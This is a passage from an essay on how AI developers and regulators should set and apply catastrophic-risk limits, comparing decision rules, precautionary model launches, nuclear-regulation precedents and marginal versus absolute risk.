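Suppose the invented company sets its upper level at 1 in 10,000 a year and its lower one at 1 in a million. The mean of 1 in 19,000 falls between them, so the company has to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. An extra filter would cost $6 million a year and remove three-quarters of the risk, preventing about 0.39 deaths a year, worth $3.9 million. The company wouldn't buy the filter under the expected-cost rule, but it must under this one, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate even if *k* is only 2. Checking the identity of every user would cost another $200 million and halve the remaining risk. That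 would prevent harm worth about $0.7 million, so the company can leave it out.

The two levels are much harder to justify than the calculation between them. The British regulator uses the same two figures, but for the yearly risk of death to one member of the public. If the 10,000 victims could be anyone among the world's 8 billion people, the model adds about 1 in 15 billion to each person's yearly risk, far below the level that normally concerns a regulator. But the regulator has a separate test for large accidents, because a risk can be tiny for each person and still threaten many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Safety engineers often lower such a limit in proportion to the number of deaths, which makes it 1 in a million a year for 10,000 deaths. The model's mean risk is more than 50 times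 as high.

The regulator wrote the 50-death test for single industrial sites, so the extended version is not British policy on AI. Still, the same estimate is negligible by one British standard and intolerable by an extension of the other. The choice between them depends on whether 10,000 people dying together is a different kind of loss from 10,000 people dying separately.

### Precaution

Under a precautionary rule, the company acts as if a threshold has been passed unless it can rule that out. To make this exact, it has to say how much doubt it will accept. If *R* is the risk, *L* the limit and *α* the accepted doubt, the company treats the model as over the limit unless

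P(*R* > *L*) < *α*.

For the invented model, there is about a 35% chance that the true risk is above the limit of 1 in 50,000. If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of being over the limit, it has to treat the model as over it. The extra filter would lower the chance to about 13%, which is still too high. To meet the 5% standard, the 95th percentile of the risk estimate must be no higher than the limit, so the company would need to cut the risk tenfold.

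This rule becomes stricter as assessors become less certain, even if their median estimate doesn't change, which gives the company a reason to investigate. But if *α* is very small, the company could never release any capable model, because nobody can completely rule out that it would cause a catastrophe. A demand for certainty can also count against withholding a model, since nobody can rule out that it would have helped prevent the next pandemic.

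Precaution is easiest to defend when acting on a false alarm costs little. Suppose some safeguards cost $20 million a year and would prevent $400 million of expected harm if the model is past a capability threshold, but none if it isn't. They are worth having if the chance that the model is past it exceeds 20/400, or 5%, so a company that compares expected costs and benefits would adopt them long before it had proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the rule in roughly this situation.

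### Three precautionary launches

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. Its policy required these protections for any model that reached a capability threshold, meaning that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

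Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, had been far enough below the threshold not to need the protections. Opus 4 did clearly better on tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers found that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections and was still determining whether it did. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved only modestly. Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold, so it did not add the protections to that model.

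The protections included classifiers that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous help, at first only help with biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from taking the weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which makes a file as large as the weights hard to steal unnoticed. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but customers could still use the model.

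Anthropic described the decision as erring on the side of caution. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how treating a model as if it had reached the level differed from reaching it. The safeguards on the day of release were the same either way, but Anthropic had made them provisional, reserving the right to remove them if later tests cleared the model. The word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was, because Anthropic's own policy required the protections for a model whose status was undecided.

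OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help novices enough to meet the definition of High. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote on X that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would still have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some of them for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as an example for other developers. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason.

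OpenAI prepared for the High threshold in cybersecurity before any of its models had reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could be High. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for writing software, was very capable in cybersecurity but still below High. In February 2026, its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

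OpenAI's official document described how the company would treat GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful and presented the classification as a finding about what the model could do. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Neither statement gives a probability. The classification would have been the same whether OpenAI's experts thought there was a 10% or a 90% chance that the model had reached the threshold. A precautionary label is useful for choosing safeguards, but assessors shouldn't use it in a risk model as if it were a test result.

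In all three cases the company added safeguards and released the product. These cases are good evidence that developers will act on a suspicion when doing so uses some computation and annoys a few customers, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a launch for the same reason. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in August 2026, when it paused work on Astra over a possible Critical rating.

### Waiting for better information

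A company can also delay its decision until it knows more. That makes sense if

expected gain from a better-informed decision > cost of waiting.

New information has value here only if it could change what the company does. Suppose three months of tests would reveal the invented model's true risk exactly. A company that applies the fixed limit to the mean can't release the model now, so it loses little by testing. There is a 65% chance that the tests will show a risk below 1 in 50,000, which would allow the release. The average risk in those cases is about 1 in 165,000. If the company released the model only after such a result, expected deaths would be more than nine-tenths lower than if it released the model now.

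A company that compares expected costs and benefits would release the model today. Waiting three months would cost it $125 million in lost benefits, and the tests would change its decision only if they showed a risk above 1 in 200. Under the assessors' distribution, the probability of that is about 1 in 3,000. The tests are therefore nearly worthless to this company, though well worth running for the other, which accepts the same risk estimate. A company that delays always needs another rule to decide which results would lead to a release.

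Real tests are also much less conclusive. Anthropic noted when it released Opus 4 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so waiting for an answer tends to delay release most in the cases where the answer matters most. The company avoided much of that delay by adding the protections first and continuing its tests after launch. It could do this because it kept the model on its own servers and could change the safeguards later. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights doesn't have that option, so waiting before publication is more valuable.

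The value judgement is about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. If the company waits, people who would have benefited from the model go without it for three months, and if it doesn't, everyone the model could harm bears the risk while the company learns. Managers who choose to wait should write down in advance which result would end the delay. Otherwise a worried manager can keep asking for one more test, and an impatient one can stop testing as soon as a result looks good.

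The table applies each rule to the invented model before and after the company adds the $6 million filter. With the filter, the mean falls to about 1 in 76,000 and the 95th percentile to 1 in 20,000.

| Rule | Without the filter | With the filter | Main value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 in 50,000, applied to the mean | Don't release | Release | How much risk is tolerable, whatever the benefit |
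| Expected cost against expected benefit | Release | Release, though the filter isn't worth its price | What a death is worth, and whether gains to some people can outweigh deaths among others |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Add the filter first | Release, if no other measure is reasonably practicable | Where the upper and lower levels lie, and how much to overspend on safety |
| Precaution, accepting 5% doubt | Treat as over the limit | Still treat as over the limit | How much doubt is acceptable |
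| Delay, for a company that uses the fixed limit | Test before deciding | No need to wait | Who bears the cost of not knowing |

The filter changes the decision under the fixed limit but not under precaution, although both rules use the same estimate of 1 in 50,000. A board that agreed on the estimate could therefore still disagree about whether to release. It would also need to decide whether to treat any such rule as binding.

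### Who may set the acceptable level

The company's engineers may know more than anyone about how often its filter fails, but they have no special knowledge of how many deaths the public should accept in return for a better model. Most of the people who would die in the hypothetical catastrophe aren't customers, shareholders or staff, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk.

Companies currently make this choice, but few make it clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from older high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. The criteria come from a method that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, helped develop, and the scores reflect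 what companies have written down, not what they do. The paper's main argument, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that a company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't see when that tolerance loosens.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to set criteria for accepting systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, but largely leaves the content of those criteria to them. A company must justify its criteria and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. As Stelling and colleagues explain, it must also give its framework to the EU's AI Office. Officials can therefore challenge a weak criterion, but the code sets no numerical threshold comparable to 1 in 50,000.

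California's SB 53, passed in 2025, specifies a level of harm but no probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The British test for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is unclear. Violations of a vague framework may also be harder to detect, so the penalty gives companies some reason to avoid stating a number.

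*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. Lawmakers risk fixing bad rules in place if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. The legislature is delaying a decision to get more information, which has the same weakness as a company's delay if nobody says what evidence would be enough to set a limit. Until a limit is set, each company decides how much risk the public bears.

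The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed experts and consulted the public on thresholds for AI. It then convened specialists at the AI Action Summit with the British AI Security Institute. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants warned against copying aviation's numerical limits, because AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Participants acknowledged that any threshold involves value judgements, which a precise probability can hide, and they wanted governments, researchers and the public to help set thresholds.

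British nuclear regulation offers a precedent for letting a regulator, rather than engineers, decide how much risk is acceptable. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and it published them for public comment in 1988. Engineers still had to estimate each plant's risk, but they no longer set the limit. Their estimates were better than those AI developers can make today, but a public limit doesn't need perfect estimates, because the regulator can tell companies how to treat uncertainty, for example by requiring them to use the mean or the 95th percentile.

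The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a similar division of work for AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, starting with the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to set the limits, the AI Security Institute to supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce those limits. It also wants the public to know who sets the limits and how to challenge them.

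On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that elected governments must shape the future of AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, wrote that Burnham had taken up many of the principles in the report by the committee Byrne chairs. Burnham proposed four international guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but none of them sets a level of acceptable risk.

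Ministers may prefer a loose limit because they also want economic growth and national security. A British limit would also affect the safety of people in other countries, who had no vote on it. These concerns are reasons for international agreement, and they apply even more strongly to a limit set by a company's executives, because voters cannot remove them.

Developers can't wait for all this before their next release, but each could already publish its limit, the statistic it compares with that limit, the amount of doubt it accepts and the value it puts on a death. None of these would help an attacker, and each would give a regulator something definite to overrule. The statistic needs as much attention as the limit. If a law set the limit at 1 in 50,000 but let companies compare it with their median estimate, a model with as much uncertainty as in the invented example could pass with an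 overall risk of 1 in 9,500.

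## Why an estimate should inform a decision and not settle it

Suppose the invented company publishes its limit, a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of an event that kills 10,000 people, and promises to compare the mean of its risk estimate with that limit. With the extra filter, the new model's mean risk is about 1 in 76,000. If the decision is risk-based, the company releases the model because the mean is below the limit. In a risk-informed decision, its managers weigh the estimate together with other stated considerations and might still decide against releasing it.

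There are three main reasons to let an estimate inform a decision but not settle it. The estimate leaves out things that matter, its error is often larger than its distance from the risk limit, and if it alone settles the decision, everyone who cares about the result has a reason to influence it. All three are partly true, but they justify less discretion for a company's managers than people usually think.

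### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 1 in 76,000 doesn't reflect the model's benefits, whether the company could withdraw the model after a mistake, or whether the likely victims are the company's customers or people who have never heard of it. It also covers only the scenarios that the assessors listed.

A defender of risk-based decisions can answer that the rule itself should account for most of this. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a regulator can allow for larger benefits by setting a looser limit. Some regulators already vary their limits according to who would be harmed. American oil and gas facilities, for example, face stricter limits on the risk to places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI company could likewise set a limit ten times lower for models whose weights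 it publishes, and its managers would still only have to compare the estimate with the limit.

It is hard to put a monetary value on the benefits of AI. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, used companies' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the result to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible.

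A rule can't include scenarios that nobody has listed. The company could tighten its limit to allow for them, but it can't tell whether to halve the limit or divide it by a hundred. This is the strongest part of the premise, but it can't justify releasing a model that fails the limit. A scenario that the assessors missed can only add to the risk of harm, so it is a reason to hold back a model that passes.

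### Errors larger than the distance to the limit

The invented model passes with a mean risk about two-thirds of the limit. The assessors' 95th percentile is 1 in 20,000. If they had put it at 1 in 13,000 and kept the same median, the mean would have been about 1 in 46,000 and the model would have failed. No assessor could justify choosing one of those percentiles over the other, so the release depends on a nearly arbitrary choice.

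This is a problem only when the mean is near the limit. If the mean were 1 in 50 million, the assessors could be wrong by a factor of 100 and the model would still pass easily.

Even when an estimate is close to the limit, uncertainty alone is not a reason to expect managers to decide better than the rule, because they have the same poor evidence. But they can treat the estimate and the limit as tied and base the decision on questions they can answer with more confidence. They know whether they can withdraw the model and whether a second safeguard would still work if the filter failed. They may also know that another month of tests would narrow the estimate's range.

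### A number that decides becomes a target

If a company will launch when the estimate is below 1 in 50,000 and delay when it is above, everyone there knows that a low estimate is preferred. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the uncertainty in risk estimation to produce the results they want and make them look plausible. As one remedy, they suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a scenario. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that attackers obtain the materials and another the chance that they release the weapon.

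That stops any single assessor from steering the overall estimate, but it doesn't help much if they are all biased in the same direction. Without the filter, the invented model's mean risk is 1 in 19,000, well above the limit. Suppose five assessors each estimate one stage, and each states a probability 18% lower than she believes. The product is then 0.82⁵, or about 37%, of what it would have been. That lowers the estimate to about 1 in 51,000, so the model passes without the filter, and nobody could prove that any of the five had deliberately understated her probability.

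Making the estimate less decisive would reduce the pressure on assessors but shift it to the managers' decision. Managers who may weigh the estimate against other things can accept a high number and find reasons to proceed. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of a limit is that it stops a company from deciding afterwards what level of risk is acceptable. The pressure on assessors therefore supports making them independent much more clearly than it supports giving managers discretion.

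### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear regulators spent more than twenty years working out how much weight to give probability estimates. Early reactor designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and designed each plant to withstand them, without calculating the probability of a disaster. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes early attempts to estimate that probability. General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, began in 1953 to study how chains of small failures could end in disaster, but its staff admitted in 1964 that they had not managed to build a working model. In 1957 the government published a report describing alarming consequences from a worst-case accident, but it had no realistic way to estimate how likely one was.

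In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission gave the problem to a team of more than 50 people led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They combined fault trees and event trees into the first full risk assessment of nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published it in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. In its press release, the NRC said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

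Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, objected to the study, particularly its summary. The NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and was sure only that its error ranges were much too narrow (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The study dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safety systems, and this made the risk look smaller. But it also gave no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look larger. Lewis agreed with a television interviewer that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*).

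Other engineers thought they could tell the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's mean risk was about 12 times too high and its error ranges were too small by a factor of 13. If that is right, the study greatly understated its uncertainty even though it overestimated the risk.

Lewis and colleagues also found that people had misused the study to judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable. The group still recommended using the study's methods more widely, because fault trees and event trees show how accidents happen and which kinds matter most. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the methods could ever justify high confidence that core meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show.

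The NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman wrote to Congress that the commission no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). In accompanying instructions, the NRC told staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could still use them to compare designs or requirements, as long as they took the criticisms into account.

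Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A minor fault led to a valve sticking open, which let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had identified minor disturbances, small leaks of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. A few months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't adequately reflect these findings. The study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but its ranking of dangers was good, and the NRC should have acted on that ranking sooner.

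### Bands with blurred edges

By 1995, the NRC wanted to use risk assessment as widely as the methods and data allowed. It put this policy into practice in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first published as *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998). In March 1999, the commission approved a paper defining risk-informed regulation (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 1999).

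The guide covers plant owners who want to change something the NRC has already approved, such as how often they test a pump. In the NRC's 2018 edition, a change should satisfy five principles. It must comply with existing regulations, unless the owner openly asks for an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. It must keep adequate safety margins, so that equipment can withstand more than the owner expects it to face. Any added risk must be small, and the owner must monitor the effects.

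The guide uses numbers mainly to apply the requirement that added risk be small. Its main measure is the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core.

| Added chance of core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC responds |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | It considers the change, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | It considers the change only if the total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
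| Above 1 in 100,000 | It does not normally consider the change |

A second set of bands, ten times stricter, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early. Even in the lowest band, the NRC only agrees to consider the change. Suppose an owner wants to replace two backup pumps of different makes with two identical, cheaper ones, and calculates an added risk of 1 in 2 million. That risk is low enough for the NRC to consider the change. But one manufacturing defect could disable both pumps, so the NRC could still refuse because the plant would lose some of its defence in depth. It could refuse even if the owner's calculation had left out such defects.

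The guide calls the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry", and the NRC examines a proposal more closely as its estimate approaches one of them. This makes sense if estimates can be wrong, because a small error near a line could change the decision. The NRC says it could in theory allow larger increases in risk, but it allows only small ones because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

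When an estimate exceeds a guideline, only the NRC, which doesn't profit from the change, has the discretion to treat the guideline as met. Some owners may approve certain changes themselves, but in this case they can only send the NRC more information and ask it to decide. An AI developer that approves its own release is in the same position as those owners, so the nuclear precedent supports giving it much less freedom than the phrase "risk-informed" might suggest.

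AI developers' estimates are weaker than reactor owners', so their position is closer to the NRC's in 1979, when it used risk estimates to compare options but didn't trust estimates of the total risk.

### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk estimates without relying on them when a model is released. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Assessors then model how AI could lead to harm, and work backwards to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold and the safeguards that would bring it back down. These become the company's capability thresholds and required safeguards. When the company has a new AI model, it mainly tests what the model can do.

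Suppose the invented company's assessors expect one attempt every 20 years at an attack that could kill 10,000 people, and think an attempt without AI has a 0.1% chance of success. To keep the added risk within 1 in 50,000 a year, a model may raise the chance of success by at most

(1/50,000) / (1/20) = 0.04 percentage points.

That is an increase from 0.1% to 0.14%, or a factor of 1.4. With a filter that keeps three-quarters of attackers from getting help, the model could add four times as much and raise the chance by a factor of 2.6. These factors give the company two capability thresholds. A model that would raise attackers' chance of success by a factor of more than 1.4 needs the filter, and above 2.6 it needs a stronger safeguard.

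The NRC's bands work on the same principle. Its safety goals limit the health risk from reactors to 0.1% of the other risks people face. But the guide's bands are based on core damage, an earlier event whose probability engineers can calculate with fewer assumptions.

The main advantage for an AI company is that its assessors make the difficult guesses before anyone knows which product those guesses will delay, and outsiders have time to examine them. A common risk threshold also helps a company compare different dangers. Without one, it might unknowingly accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

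These thresholds still depend on guesses, though. If attackers try every two years instead of every 20, the first threshold falls from a factor of 1.4 to 1.04. A manager who sees only that a model is "below the threshold" may not know that this depends on a guess about how often attackers try. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them, alongside expert judgement and the principles of safe design. They would also let companies use risk estimates directly when deciding whether to release a model, as one consideration among several. For example, an estimate above the threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

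Setting the risk threshold is difficult too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries, where the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The threshold also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, such as flying debris, and later replaced this with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three.

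Later work supports the proposal in part. The Frontier Model Forum also defends capability thresholds as easier to measure than risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that such thresholds leave out who is trying to cause harm. A risk model could supply that information, but the threshold would reflect only what assessors assumed when they set it, so the company would have to recalculate it whenever attackers changed their behaviour. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for defining their risk tolerance, which suggests little progress on the first step. The disagreement between the human and simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study shows how hard the next step is.

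### The case for a binding rule

The strongest argument against leaving decisions to judgement comes from psychology. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and forms an opinion, with mechanical prediction, in which someone puts the same facts into a formula or fixed rule and accepts the answer. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method almost always did at least as well as the experts.

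*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a statistical analysis of this research, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. The advantage didn't depend on the type of expert or how experienced they were. Experts did relatively worse when their information included interviews, which suggests that a vivid impression can distract people from better evidence. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found "somewhat greater accuracy for statistical methods".

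Like clinicians, executives deciding on a release combine many facts into one judgement, and they hear some of those facts from colleagues who want to launch. If experienced clinicians do no better than a formula, executives have to explain why they would do better than one.

The second argument for a binding rule is that companies can use discretion to escape their own thresholds. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for new biological weapons shows how much can depend on a few words. A company with discretion doesn't even need to change the wording, because it can decide that something else outweighs the threshold. Koessler and colleagues expect companies to consider, among other things, whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. In a competitive industry, a company could give that reason for almost every launch.

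### Prediction without feedback

In the studies that Grove and his colleagues collected, researchers knew the outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered, so they could count how often the expert and the formula had been right. They usually also used those outcomes to build the formula. Nobody can build a formula for AI catastrophes this way, because there are no past cases. A company that multiplies guesses together and compares the product with a limit is following a mechanical procedure, but it has none of the evidence that made the formulas accurate.

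The studies also measured predictions, not choices. A formula might predict better than a doctor which patients will relapse, but it can't determine how much risk of relapse is worth accepting for a shorter hospital stay. Setting a limit of 1 in 50,000 requires the same kind of value judgement.

The lack of outcomes also weakens executives' judgement, since they have never learned from experience which models cause catastrophes. A formula keeps part of its advantage even without feedback, because it produces the same result from the same facts even when a launch is close. The research therefore doesn't prove that a fixed limit would prevent catastrophes better than executives would, but it doesn't justify letting them overrule a limit because they feel confident.

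The evidence applies best to the parts of the decision whose outcomes a company can observe. For example, a company can learn whether a set of test results predicts that outsiders will get past its filter within a month. It could use a formula to combine those results, and rely on judgement to choose the tests and spot scenarios that nobody has listed.

Meehl himself described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is certain and decisive, and the formula didn't include it. Executives who overrule a limit will usually have reasons that are much less certain and decisive.

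### Rules that bend in one direction

A company has options between a rule that decides everything and managers who may decide anything. Suppose it considers 100 models over many years, and 15 of them are too dangerous to release. Its rule stops 10 of the dangerous models and 10 acceptable ones, and lets the other five dangerous models through. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when different people may depart from the rule.

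| Departures from the rule | Dangerous models released | Acceptable models held back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| Managers overturn half the refusals, no better than at random | 10 | 5 |
| Managers overturn six refusals and are right about five | 6 | 5 |
| Managers may only add refusals; they add eight and are right about two | 3 | 16 |

Two of these arrangements hold back the same five acceptable models, but one releases four more of the dangerous models than the other. Letting managers overturn refusals helps only when they know something that the rule leaves out.

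A company could follow its rule by default and allow an exception only if its managers write down, before the release, why this case is different. A good reason is a relevant fact that the estimate didn't account for. For instance, the estimate may assume that the company will publish the model's weights, when it has since decided to keep them private. "A competitor is about to launch" is a bad reason even if it is true, because the company knew about competition when it set its limit. One check is to ask whether managers could have given the same reason for the last three models. A determined executive can still get a poor reason written down, but a reviewer can later use the record to check whether the stated facts were true.

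Under a stricter arrangement, managers may hold back a model that passes the rule but may not release one that fails. This fits the two strongest points in the case for judgement, since unlisted scenarios only add risk and a company has more reason to underestimate danger than to exaggerate it. It also resembles the NRC's treatment of owners who approve their own changes. However, nobody inside the company can then correct a rule that is too strict. In the table, 16 acceptable models are not released, including any that would have helped defenders. A company that foresees this might also choose a loose limit at the start so that it never needs an exception. The NRC lets an owner whose estimate is too high apply to the regulator, and an AI company could similarly send requests for exceptions to someone who doesn't gain from the release.

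Developers can avoid some of the argument by making if-then commitments, which fix the response before the case arises: "if a model can do this, we will have that safeguard in place before we take the next step". The capability thresholds in safety frameworks are mostly if-then commitments. The invented company could promise not to release a model without the filter if the model multiplies attackers' success by more than 1.4. This condition depends on what the model can do, so the company can test it within weeks and doesn't need a new estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe.

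A test has to be able to show whether the condition is met. A result like that of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, with its range from 0.74 to 2.62, would not show whether a model was above or below 1.4. Unless the commitment also states what happens after an unclear result, the company will again be relying on its managers' discretion. The natural default is to add the safeguard, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their precautionary launches.

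A company can also rewrite a self-imposed commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Some changes are justified, because a threshold written two years ago may rest on a mistaken understanding of how attacks work. A company could allow such changes and still make the commitment harder to evade by letting stricter versions take effect immediately and looser ones only after the next model's release. Managers who wanted to launch the current model would then gain nothing by loosening its threshold.

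## A developer's own risk and the risk its rivals pose

Competition is a poor reason for a developer to exceed a risk limit, but rivals affect how much good it can do by holding back. Withholding a model may protect nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but rivals' products don't change the benefit of holding back if the main danger is that the model escapes from its own developer's computers.

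### Absolute and marginal risk

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic defined marginal risk as the risk its systems impose on top of the risk from other developers' systems. It defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

This is an unusual meaning of "absolute". Most people would take a company's absolute risk to be the risk from its own models, and doctors use the phrase for a probability rather than a ratio of two probabilities. Anthropic doesn't use the word consistently. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of its safety framework, uses "remaining absolute risk" to mean the risk left after the company's safeguards.

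Suppose five developers have similar models, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe through an accident during training. (The 1% is invented.) The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With only four developers, it would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The fifth developer adds about 0.96 percentage points, nearly all of its own 1%, so the risk its rivals pose is almost no excuse for its own.

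Now suppose the danger is misuse, and the same attackers could use any of the five models equally well. They have a 1% chance a year of succeeding if at least one model is available. That chance is the same with four models as with five, so the fifth adds no risk. But each of the five developers can reason this way about its own model. If they all do, none holds back and the 1% risk remains, although it would disappear if all five held back.

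| | Independent accidents | Attackers who switch freely |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if only one developer existed | 1% | 1% |
| Risk from all five (Anthropic's "absolute" risk) | 4.9% | 1% |
| Risk the fifth developer adds ("marginal" risk) | 0.96 points | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the five marginal risks add up to zero even though the five companies together cause the whole 1%. Marginal risk is therefore a bad way to divide responsibility, because it measures only what would change if one company acted and the others carried on as before. A board also needs the absolute figure, which shows what happens if every company behaves as the board's own does.

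Most real cases of misuse lie between the two columns. If *s* is the share of the harm that attackers would still do with another model, then

marginal risk = own risk × (1 − *s*).

With an own risk of 1% and an *s* of 90%, the marginal risk is 0.1%.

The value of *s* depends on rivals' safeguards. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success with an unfiltered model and a 0.25% chance with a filtered one. If all five companies use filters, the total risk is 0.25%. If one company drops its filter, attackers move to its model and the total rises to 1%. But if a rival already offers an equally good model without a filter, the total is 1% whatever the company does. Removing a filter therefore adds the most risk when all rivals use filters, and a company has to recalculate *s* whenever a rival changes its safeguards.

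### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

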